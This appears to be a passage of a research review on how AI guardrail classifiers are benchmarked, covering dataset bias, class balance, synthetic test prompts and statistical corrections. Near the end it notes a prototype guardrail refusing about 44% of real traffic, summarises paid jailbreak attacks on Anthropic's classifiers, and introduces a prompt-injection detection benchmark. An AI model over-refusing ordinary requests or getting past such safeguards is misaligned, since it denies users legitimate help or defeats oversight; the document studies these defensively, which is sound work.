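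The 8B model's average F1 over Alibaba's seven datasets is 86.2% in strict mode and 86.3% in loose mode. Alibaba's headline figure is 90.0% because it uses the better mode for each dataset. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival guardrail, averages 87.0%, which is higher than the 8B model's average in either mode but lower than the headline figure. The headline figure is still informative for an operator who can choose the mode that fits its own policy, but the operator first has to find out which mode that is, which may take labelled prompts from its own product.

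Labels seem to differ more between datasets for prompts than for answers. Alibaba suggests that some dataset makers allow borderline prompts because the main model will probably answer them safely, while others want to stop any risky prompt before it reaches the model. Both policies are reasonable, and the right one for a product depends partly on whether another guardrail checks the answers.

### A benchmark whose safe samples all come from one source

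Harsh and colleagues at Domyn, an AI company, compiled a benchmark of 79,331 samples from four public datasets. It covers only certain categories, such as violence, harassment and self-harm.

| Dataset | Safe | Unsafe | How the samples got their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | Automatic toxicity score above or below 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | Human annotation |
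| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | All unsafe |
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | All unsafe |
| Total | 35,938 | 43,393 | |

Every safe sample comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text found on the web. A rule that ignores whether a sample is harmful and labels it unsafe unless it comes from that dataset would correctly label all 35,938 safe samples and the 11,810 unsafe ones from the other three datasets. Its accuracy would be 60.2% (47,748/79,331) and its recall 27.2% (11,810/43,393), with no false positives.

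The rule did better than OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which had 55.6% accuracy and 24.9% recall. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had lower accuracy than the rule (58.6%) but higher recall (33.3%). The comparison shows that a system can get a respectable score on this benchmark without being able to recognise harm. It does not show that any of the guardrails used the source as a shortcut, because they did not train on this benchmark.

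The benchmark also contains no safe samples from BeaverTails, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, which consist of questions and requests like the prompts a chatbot receives. A guardrail could therefore flag every question about medicine or weapons in these three datasets without raising a false alarm.

Recall also depends heavily on the source. The last column is the plain average of the four datasets' recalls. Harsh and colleagues do not report this average.

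| Guardrail | All unsafe samples | RealToxicity-Prompts | BeaverTails | Strong-REJECT | HarmBench | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.0% | 80.1% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 73.0% | 88.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 62.2% | 94.2% | 100% | 99.0% | 88.9% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 86.8% |
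| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 71.5% | 30.8% | 23.4% | 6.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 20.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 55.1% |

Qwen3Guard-4B caught only 84 of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, ranking eleventh of the 14 guardrails on that dataset, while five others caught all 154. Catching the other 70 would have raised its overall recall by less than 0.2 points, because StrongREJECT supplies 0.4% of the unsafe samples and RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73%. If each dataset counted equally, Qwen3Guard-4B would drop from first to sixth and Nemotron Safety would lead.

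In the table, Llama Guard 4 caught more than 90% of the requests in StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and most of its misses were toxic web text. These results support a narrower conclusion than Harsh and colleagues' warning that large guardrails such as Llama Guard miss most unsafe content. Missing toxic web text matters to an operator who moderates comments, but less to one who wants to block harmful requests to a chatbot.

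Some of those misses may not be mistakes. RealToxicityPrompts splits each text into an opening and a continuation, and an automatic tool scored both for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores to label the sample, but they tested the guardrails on prompts only. If an opening scored 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average would be 0.55 and the sample would be labeled unsafe. A guardrail that saw only the mild opening and allowed it would count as having missed a harmful prompt.

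Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that taking all the safe samples from a single source could bias the results. To check this, they compared results on RealToxicityPrompts with those on the other datasets and concluded that the rankings stay stable. Qwen3Guard-4B has the highest recall on both large datasets, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, has the lowest on all four. But EthicalEye, another small toxicity classifier, ranks third on RealToxicityPrompts and thirteenth on BeaverTails and StrongREJECT. An operator whose prompts resemble the smaller datasets would choose a different guardrail from the one that tops the combined ranking.

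### Two cut-offs that change the ranking

The benchmark's results also depend on two cut-offs, one of which determines whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict counts as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which gave the 4B model a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 68.8%. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.8% and raises precision to 89.1%. The guardrail then falls from second to eighth when ranked by F1, and falls further when ranked by recall.

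Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harm is worse than flagging something harmless, so they rank guardrails by recall and count "controversial" as unsafe. That may suit some products, but a guardrail that flagged every sample would have ranked first, with a recall of 100%. Its F1 would have been 70.7%, higher than eight of the 14 guardrails scored.

The other cut-off is the toxicity score above which a sample from RealToxicityPrompts counts as unsafe. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 90.6% to 24.4% without changing any of the guardrails' decisions.

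| | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share | 90.6% | 54.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, recall | 71.2% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, precision | 96.5% | 68.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, F1 | 81.9% | 75.6% | 49.4% |
| Granite Guardian, F1 | 69.2% | 72.6% | 55.3% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 95.1% | 70.7% | 39.3% |

At the cut-off of 0.3, flagging everything would have earned a higher F1 than either guardrail.

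Harsh and colleagues correctly point out that Qwen3Guard-4B has the highest recall at every cut-off, followed by Nemotron Safety and WildGuard. But its F1 rank falls from first at a cut-off of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7, where Granite Guardian leads. They justify the cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, although all five leading guardrails score slightly higher at 0.4. Even a clear peak would be a poor reason to choose a cut-off, because the labels are supposed to be the standard for judging the guardrails.

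### How class balance moves F1

Changing the toxicity cut-off changes both the meaning of "unsafe" and the number of unsafe samples. The second change affects F1 even when a guardrail is equally good at recognising harm in both cases. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

F1 = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f)

When p falls, there are fewer unsafe prompts to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake, so precision and F1 fall too.

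The share of harmful prompts in a test set can greatly change a guardrail's F1 score, even when its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for Taiwanese Mandarin, used two common test sets. Of its 2,853 human-labelled prompts from ToxicChat, 362 (13%) were harmful. Of its 359 prompts from Aegis, 233 (65%) were harmful, partly because it counted the label "needs caution" as harmful. A guardrail with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both sets would have an F1 of 67% on ToxicChat and 89% on Aegis. On the larger ToxicChat test set that Artificial Analysis used, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, its F1 would be 53%.

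A low F1 on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail handles real chatbot prompts badly, and it cannot by itself show a policy mismatch. Comparing Qwen3Guard's two modes can show one, because each dataset's class balance is the same in both modes.

FlexBench was built to measure the effect of policy, but its class balance changes with the policy. It scores the same 2,000 prompts under three policies. Half the prompts are benign, and the rest are spread evenly over four levels of severity. The strict policy allows only benign prompts, while the loose one also allows prompts of low and moderate severity, so the unsafe share falls from 50% to 25%. Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy, and Qwen3Guard's F1 still fell by 19.2% from the strict policy to the loose one. If a guardrail had 85% recall and a 15% false-positive rate under both policies, its F1 would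 fall from 85% to 74%. Class balance could therefore account for roughly half of Qwen3Guard's fall.

In the extreme case, a dataset contains only unsafe prompts. Precision is then always 100%, which inflates F1. For example, Qwen3Guard-4B's recall of 54.5% on StrongREJECT becomes an F1 of 70.6%. A stricter guardrail also cannot score lower on such a dataset, which can hide how often it flags harmless prompts. Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked as guardrails, Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest miss rate on harmful items, at 8%, but it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. It came last in Hu's ranking, which uses about equal numbers of both.

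Class balance in the training data matters too. Alibaba found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its guardrail allow some borderline prompts it had previously flagged.

### A held-out test with uniform labels

GuardZoo's developers also tested guardrails on unseen sources. They trained the guardrails on samples from seven of the nine datasets and held out all 6,663 samples from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. They had relabelled all nine datasets under one policy, so conflicting labels should explain much less of any drop in score than in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test.

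The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3% on new samples from the seven known sources and 36.9% on samples from the two held-out sources. Its accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%, because most held-out samples are safe, and a guardrail can classify those correctly while missing most of the harmful ones.

The developers do not report the unsafe share of the held-out set, but accuracy and F1 together put limits on it. If a guardrail gets a share E of all samples wrong, the share it correctly flags as unsafe is F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)). For Qwen3Guard-8B, this is 0.369 × 0.1855 / (2 × 0.631), or 5.4% of the held-out samples. Even if all its errors were misses, the unsafe share could be at most 5.4% + 18.6% = 24%. By the same calculation for ShieldGemma-9B, the share must be at least 15%. In the test on known sources, the unsafe share must be at least 58%.

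An unsafe share of 20% in the held-out set fits these limits and the benchmark's total of 16,423 unsafe samples. About 58.5% of the samples from known sources would then be unsafe. We can use these two shares to estimate each guardrail's recall and false-positive rate, and the F1 it would have had on the held-out set if only the class balance had changed.

| Fine-tuned guardrail | F1, known sources | F1, held-out | F1 if only class balance changed | Estimated recall, known → held-out | Estimated false-positive rate, known → held-out |
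|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% | 67% | 98% → 27% | 24% → 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4% | 46.4% | 67% | 98% → 37% | 23% → 5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.5% | 66.1% | 67% | 96% → 74% | 22% → 13% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% | 67% | 97% → 77% | 24% → 14% |

Class balance explains about 24 of the 54 F1 points that Qwen3Guard-8B lost. Other unsafe shares within the limits give an expected F1 of 61% to 71%, so class balance probably explains between 20 and 30 points. The rest reflects a real change in the guardrail's decisions. It caught nearly all the unsafe samples from known sources, but only 23% to 35% of those from held-out sources. Its accuracy of 81.5% is hardly better than the 80% a guardrail would get by allowing everything.

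LlamaGuard3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B lost about as much F1 as the change in class balance predicts, but the new sources did make a difference to them. Both models missed many more unsafe samples and raised fewer false alarms, and these changes happened to cancel out in the F1.

All four guardrails flagged a smaller share of both harmful and safe prompts on the held-out sources, so their thresholds may be part of the problem. Lowering them might recover some of the lost recall. AUC would show how well the guardrails still rank harmful prompts above safe ones, but the developers report only accuracy and F1. The kinds of risk also differ, since only the known sources include records of AI agents at work.

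Fine-tuning may have made Qwen3Guard worse on ordinary chatbot prompts. Alibaba's original 8B model had an F1 of about 69% in strict mode and over 81% in loose mode on each of the two held-out datasets. Those figures use the datasets' original labels, so they are not directly comparable with 36.9%, but the difference is large enough that it is worth testing the original model on the new labels.

### Whether more datasets cure the bias or pool it

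Adding datasets reduces bias if the new ones have different faults from the old ones. The three datasets that Harsh and colleagues added to RealToxicityPrompts contain no safe samples, so they could not improve the estimate of the false-positive rate. Adding them raised the unsafe share from 47% to 55% and Qwen3Guard-4B's F1 from 68.9% to 75.6%. The larger benchmark covers more kinds of harm, but its F1 is harder to interpret than the F1 on RealToxicityPrompts alone.

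Hu's benchmark is the best evidence in favour of pooling. It takes about 200 items from each of seven datasets, half of them harmful, so no dataset dominates and each one measures both kinds of error. Leaving out any one dataset did not change the ranking by F1. But Hu ranked only five models, and even the closest two were 3 points apart. The top two guardrails in the Domyn benchmark differ by 0.4 points, so Hu's stable ranking is weak evidence that their order would also hold.

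New benchmarks also tend to reuse the same datasets. GuardZoo, FlexBench, Hu's benchmark and the tests by Alibaba, Astroware AI and ServiceNow all include prompts from both the Aegis and WildGuard collections. If many jokes in either collection are mislabelled, those errors affect all six tests unless somebody relabels the prompts. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independently collected sets. Likewise, GuardBench's 40 datasets are 40 separate checks only if their makers gathered and labelled the prompts independently.

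Relabelling removes only one kind of bias. GuardZoo's uniform labels make its sources comparable, but they cannot add safe prompts that a source lacks or make web text resemble chatbot prompts. Even with uniform labels, recall falls on GuardZoo's held-out sources.

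## Whether prompts written by a language model can stand in for real ones

A language model can write prompts that existing datasets lack. In direct comparisons, synthetic prompts have been much easier than human-written ones in some cases and harder in others, so a builder cannot apply a standard correction to scores on the synthetic ones. The size and direction of the error depend on which harms the builder listed, which examples the model imitated, how it wrote and labelled the prompts, and which prompts the builder discarded.

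### The list of harms and the seed examples

A synthetic test set contains only harms that somebody listed. *Poly-Guard*, two of whose developers work at the security vendor Virtue AI, takes its list from official documents. A software agent collected more than 150 policies in eight domains, including finance, law and education, and GPT-4o extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from them. The resulting list covers harms that general lists omit. OpenAI's text moderation service caught none of the unsafe finance examples, probably because it has no category for most of them. But policies describe harms that institutions already recognise. A new kind of misuse would be missing from the test and from any training data built on the same list, so a guardrail could allow it without lowering its score.

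Detailed lists are also harder to check. In *NodeSyn*, a Google paper, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft two levels of topics, and reviewers agreed with at least 90% of them. On the third and most specific level, experts disagreed too much for manual labelling to be practical, so the team trained a model on 2,576 examples from experts instead. Reviewers judged 88% of its topics accurate, compared with 60% for the untrained model.

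The next step is to write a few seed examples for the model to imitate. Ilin and colleagues at Apple illustrate this with a music app. One seed, written by a person, is a request for songs to play when everything feels pointless, and it doesn't mention self-harm. To generate more requests, they use a template with instructions to treat the harmful theme literally, in the most tactless or distressing way, and in one short sentence. Prompts from such a template are overt, so a guardrail could catch all of them and still miss a user who only hints.

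### How generated text differs from what people write

Language models tend to write longer, tidier and more polite messages than people do. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real chatbot messages with a model's reconstructions of them. A judge model rated each message from 1 to 5 for how much it read like a user's. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real messages were also shorter and less formal. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29.0% of human customers' messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and the humans in 15.3%. The paper concludes that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the AI agents they test.

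Toxic text written by language models can also be a poor substitute for text written by people. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had several models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones and used the pairs to train detoxifiers, which turn toxic text into neutral text. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. One model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. On human-written test sentences, the detoxifier trained on human data had a combined quality score of 0.481, and those trained on synthetic data scored between 0.322 and 0.459.

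Pletenev and colleagues blame the narrow vocabulary, but their figures only partly support this. Among the sets made from the same neutral sentences, the one with the fewest distinct insults (293) produced a better detoxifier than the one with the second most (342), with scores of 0.451 and 0.434. The lowest scores came from sets in which the models had added insults to already negative reviews, which often changed the meaning. Repetition still matters in a test set, because a guardrail that recognises one common word can catch many of the unsafe prompts.

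Writing more prompts with the same model adds less and less variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as more answers were collected, vocabulary grew much more slowly in model-written answers than in human ones. Ilin and colleagues saw a similar limit when training a small guardrail. Their first 100,000 synthetic prompts raised its F1 on the real prompts in ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59, but with a million prompts the F1 was 0.55.

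Refusals also distort synthetic datasets. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama-3 were reluctant or unable to write explicitly toxic text, even with instructions designed to get it. If a builder discards the refusals, the worst harms are most likely to be missing from the dataset.

Many developers therefore use uncensored models, which can create a new shortcut. Ilin and colleagues used safety-trained models to write safe prompts and uncensored models to write unsafe ones. A classifier could learn to identify which kind of model wrote a prompt without learning anything about harm. They tested on public datasets, where this shortcut would help little, but it would raise scores on a test set made the same way. Lakara and colleagues listed some signs that text may be synthetic: missing technical details, overly generic wording and unnatural coherence.

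Some evidence suggests that model-written prompts can stand in for real ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's moderation service still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and test results for these did not differ significantly from those for their originals. However, the models worked from real posts, so they did not have to invent the content. The study also dropped the 16 rewrites that the moderation service no longer flagged, which made the two groups more alike.

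### Labels set by instruction

Poly-Guard's labels come from the instructions used to generate the prompts. A model with little or no safety training wrote prompts that broke a particular rule. In a step called "detoxification prompting", a model then wrote a safe version of each one on the same topic with the opposite intent. For example, a request for help hiding losses from investors might become a question about how auditors find hidden losses.

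With these pairs, a guardrail can't use the topic to guess the label, which is a common shortcut. The pairs can also expose a guardrail that flags at random. If the safe and unsafe examples are equal in number, as the pairing suggests, Poly-Guard's published F1 and recall imply that LlamaGuard-3-1B flagged 44% of the unsafe examples about messaging platforms and 45% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing. The same guardrail had the highest accuracy on Young's new prompts, only 10 of which were harmless.

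The estimates also depend heavily on the rewriting. The smaller Granite Guardian flagged about 48% of the safe messaging examples but 4% of the safe finance ones. The model may be better at classifying finance examples, or the finance rewrites may be more obviously harmless. A rewrite can leave some of the harm in place, which makes the label wrong, or add words such as "prevent" and "comply" that give the label away. To check for such words, a tester could train a simple word-counting classifier on half of the pairs and test it on the rest.

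Astroware AI builds similar pairs on a larger scale. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a single process guided by written rules produced 1,227,290 training prompts and 10,451 test prompts. About 48% of all the prompts are harmless but close to breaking a rule. The company separated the training and test prompts to prevent leakage, but both express the same rules in the same style. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the guardrail would recognise a breach worded by a customer.

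### Filtering out the hard prompts

Instructions produce some wrong labels, so builders usually clean the data. Ilin and colleagues asked several language models whether each prompt was safe, and removed any prompt whose label a confident majority contradicted. They also tried keeping only synthetic prompts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar to those of real prompts. Training on the prompts that passed this second filter raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77.

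They used these filters on training data, where losing some good examples does little harm if the classifier learns better from the rest. In a test set, the same filter can raise the score without any change to the guardrail, because it removes hard prompts that the judges got wrong along with prompts that were mislabeled.

Suppose a synthetic test set has 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, all correctly labelled. Guardrail A classifies 98% of the easy prompts and 60% of the hard ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is (784 + 120)/1,000, or 90.4%. The filter then keeps 760 easy prompts and 80 hard ones. If A's accuracy on each kind stays the same, its overall accuracy rises to (744.8 + 48)/840, or 94.4%. Guardrail B is slightly worse than A on easy prompts and much better on hard ones.

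| Invented guardrail | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| B | 96% | 75% | 91.8% | 94.0% |

B is the better guardrail before filtering, but A ranks first afterward because the filter removed most of the prompts on which B was stronger. The bias would be larger if A resembled the judges, since the filter would remove more of the prompts that A gets wrong. If A were right on 75% of the 80 remaining hard prompts, its accuracy would be 95.8%.

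The number of contested items that are really mislabelled varies. *DatBench* (2026), a study of tests for models that read images, used a judge model to find faulty questions among those that every model had answered incorrectly. The judge removed 131 of 342 such questions from a set about diagrams and 234 of 608 from a set of mathematics problems. In both cases it kept about 62% as valid but hard. A filter based only on the models' answers would have discarded these valid questions too.

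A tester can instead keep the contested prompts, have people check their labels and report the score on them separately. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does something similar with records of AI agents at work. It counts a record as ambiguous if its strict and lenient human labels differ, so the outputs of the models being tested don't affect which records are ambiguous.

### When one model family does everything

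Language models tend to do well on tests they wrote themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025). Each model wrote 200 texts per language in four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and each model judged the translations of the texts it had written. On average, each model ranked itself first.

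Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the difference between the rank a model gave itself and the rank the other models gave it. When the model only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, its advantage was between 0.09 and 0.24 places out of three. When the model also judged the translations, its advantage was between 0.26 and 0.55 places. The models were told to vary the topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The effect should be smaller in English, where models write more varied text.

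Wrong labels can bias a synthetic test more than its style does. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, and compared this ratio with the one from a test written by people. The models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% and 80% of this bias, respectively, to wrong labels, and the rest to the choice of questions and the style. A model that labels a question incorrectly tends to make the same mistake when it answers, so its wrong answer counts as correct.

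Neither study tested guardrails, but this mechanism could be stronger for them. Two models can choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but with only two labels, a guardrail and a labelling model that are both wrong about a prompt always agree. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, so the guardrail's measured accuracy is 82% when its true accuracy is 90%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, its measured accuracy is 100%. A guardrail built on the same model that labelled the test would probably score somewhere in between.

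Using several model families reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues had models reword one another's questions and correct their labels after seeing the other models' answers. They then combined the tests, giving more weight to those that agreed with the rest. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

### Synthetic and human-written prompts side by side

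Rashid and colleagues compared three kinds of prompts about medical advice and self-harm: human-written prompts from published datasets, generic prompts that a language model wrote from ordinary instructions, and prompts that NodeSyn wrote from its detailed topics and published sources about real harms. Four unnamed language models answered all the prompts, and another model rated the answers. A medical answer failed if it had no disclaimer, and a self-harm answer failed if it was harmful or risky.

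| Topic and model | Failures, human-written | Failures, generic synthetic | Failures, NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm, B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm, C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
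| Self-harm, D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

The generic prompts were easier than the human-written ones in seven of the eight comparisons, and they also changed the ranking. On medical advice, model B failed most often on the human-written prompts but tied for the fewest failures on the generic ones, so a builder relying on the generic set could have chosen the worst of the four models. On self-harm, the models ranked in the same order on NodeSyn's prompts as on the human-written ones, and B also ranked last on NodeSyn's medical advice prompts. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that detailed topics and real sources make synthetic prompts more useful for comparing systems.

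Synthetic prompts do not give realistic failure rates. On self-harm, the four models failed on an average of 7.9% of human-written prompts, 5.1% of generic synthetic prompts and 16.5% of NodeSyn's synthetic prompts. Rashid and colleagues treat a high failure rate as the mark of a good test set, which makes sense for finding weaknesses. But a builder who wants to know how often a product will fail needs prompts as difficult as those its users write, and neither synthetic set provides them. The model that rated the answers was also wrong about 60 of the 700 that people checked.

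The study then gave the self-harm prompts to three unnamed guardrails. One allowed 13.7% of the human-written prompts and 56.4% of NodeSyn's. Rashid and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the guardrail, which may recognise only explicit content. But they count every allowed prompt as a failure, and their reviewers checked only whether the prompts were about self-harm, not whether a guardrail should block them. NodeSyn writes some of its prompts from the point of view of researchers and healthcare professionals. Many operators would want a guardrail to allow a nurse's question about the severity of an injury, so the guardrail may have been right to allow some of NodeSyn's prompts.

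### When real prompts are too rare to collect

The best argument for synthetic prompts is that some dangerous prompts hardly ever occur. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for an AI assistant for cancer patients, starting from 79,658 search queries on a Czech cancer centre's website. The guardrail grades each query from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, where 2 means an emergency, and from 0 to 2 for psychological urgency, where 2 means suicidal intent. They found only 28 real medical emergencies and 2 real expressions of suicidal intent, so they filled the gaps in their 400-query evaluation pool with synthetic queries. These make up about 65% of the pool's medical emergencies and 97% of its suicidal queries.

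Synthetic prompts also spare people from writing and reading such material all day, as Rashid and colleagues point out. A guardrail that allows a clear statement of suicidal intent needs fixing, even if a model wrote the statement. Finding such failures requires a plausible prompt with a correct label, but not a representative sample.

Řeháček and colleagues kept real and synthetic queries separate. Two oncologists graded 200 queries, 90 of them real, and the main results use only the real ones. The researchers measured agreement with the oncologists using a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Two open language models used for comparison scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on synthetic queries, but between 0.64 and 0.89 on real ones. The new guardrail's score for medical urgency was about the same on both, 0.63 and 0.65. It was therefore far behind on synthetic queries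 but level with the weaker language model on real ones, where that model scored 0.64.

The synthetic queries may have been easier for reasons other than their style. They were meant to be emergencies, and a clear emergency is easier to grade than a borderline complaint. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and the researchers kept only those to which a smaller version of the same model gave the intended grade. The two language models used for comparison also come from OpenAI, so the same queries may be easy for them too. The researchers avoided part of this problem in the training data by using Google's Gemini to write the queries.

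Řeháček and colleagues also checked their guardrail on the 28 real medical emergencies. It missed none, while one of the language models missed 8. But the guardrail raised a false alarm on 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, while that language model raised none. They could not run a comparable check for suicidal intent, and they say that performance on real queries of this kind is the least certain.

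A company can train a guardrail on synthetic data without relying on such data for the final test, as Anthropic did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails that protect the company's Claude models against jailbreaks seeking information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each kind, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then varied the text by translating it, rewording it and adding known jailbreak techniques.

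An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype guardrail and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

To reduce false alarms in the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Many of the test attacks were machine-made, but the researchers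 discarded those that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This filter keeps disguised attacks that work, which a filter based on judges' opinions of the prompt might remove. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) again evaluates later versions using human attacks and refusals in their first week of real use.

These results support using synthetic data for training. They provide little evidence about whether a synthetic test alone would have been enough, because Anthropic also had paid attackers and a large chatbot with real users.

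### Correcting a large synthetic sample with a small real one

If a builder pools 100 real prompts with 2,000 synthetic ones, the pooled score is almost entirely the synthetic score. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way to use both kinds of data while limiting the damage that bad synthetic data can do. Their method works with many statistical procedures, including tests of whether a guardrail's recall is above some target.

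The builder chooses two numbers in advance: α, the acceptable chance of a false claim, and ε, the extra risk worth taking to benefit from the synthetic data. The method then runs the same statistical test three times:

1. On the real prompts, with an error limit of α.
2. On the real prompts, with a looser limit of α + ε.
3. On the real and synthetic prompts together, with a limit of α.

The builder may make the claim if the first test supports it, or if the second and third both do. Either way, the real prompts must pass the looser test, so the chance of a false claim is at most α + ε, however misleading the synthetic prompts are.

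Suppose a builder has 100 real unsafe prompts and wants to claim a recall above 80%, with α and ε both at 5%. A guardrail with a recall of exactly 80% would miss 13 or fewer of the prompts 4.7% of the time, 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time, and 15 or fewer 12.9% of the time. The first test therefore allows up to 13 misses and the second up to 14. Synthetic prompts make a difference only if the guardrail misses exactly 14. With fewer misses, the real prompts are enough to support the claim, and with more, no number of synthetic prompts can support it.

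That is a small gain for doubling the permitted risk. Bashari and colleagues suggest setting ε to a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half. In this example, even a half would raise the limit to 7.5%, which still allows only 13 misses, so the synthetic prompts would have no effect. The gains can be larger in other problems. Their test on predicted protein structures used 10 real proteins and 1,000 synthetic examples. For one protein, the method that used only real data rejected the whole prediction as too uncertain, while the combined method accepted 14% of it.

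Another of their experiments shows why looking at synthetic data is a poor way to judge it. They used generated photographs to set up a system that lists possible labels for a picture, aiming for the list to contain the right label 95% of the time. The generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked convincing, but when they used only those pictures for the setup, the list contained the right label only 60% of the time.

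The guarantee holds only if the real prompts are independent random draws from the prompts the builder wants to make a claim about. It does not cover a sample of last year's prompts if users have changed, or one that contains only prompts an earlier guardrail flagged. The 90 real queries in the cancer study would not be a random sample of all patients' queries, because the researchers deliberately chose more high-risk ones. The guarantee also requires correct labels for the real prompts and a statistical test that is valid on its own.

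Bashari and colleagues also recommend first checking whether error rates on the real and synthetic data differ significantly, and ignoring the synthetic data if they do. The synthetic queries in the cancer study might well fail that check, since both language models did much better on them than on real queries.

The method cannot help when there are almost no real prompts, which is when builders most need synthetic ones. A guardrail with a recall of 80% would have a 64% chance of catching both of the real suicidal queries, so catching both is far too little evidence that recall is above 80%. Even with the looser limit of 10% on that chance, the builder would need at least 11 real queries and a guardrail that caught every one.

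## From a test score to error rates in use

A guardrail's test score can differ from its error rates in use because of sampling error, bias or both. Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. Bias comes from a difference between the test and real use, either in the prompts or in their labels. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces sampling error but not bias, so a large test can give a precise but wrong estimate of the error rates in use.

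### A perfect score on 80 prompts

The synthetic benchmark in *Beyond Pattern Matching* has both problems. Munirathinam, an independent researcher, built the benchmark and the detectors it tests. The benchmark has 80 documents based on six templates, such as a financial report and a team email. Thirty contain an injected instruction in one of five styles, and 50 contain a harmless passage instead. One of the detectors looks for abrupt changes in writing style, because an injected instruction usually has a different author from the surrounding text. Together with 26 rule-based detectors, it classified all 80 documents correctly.

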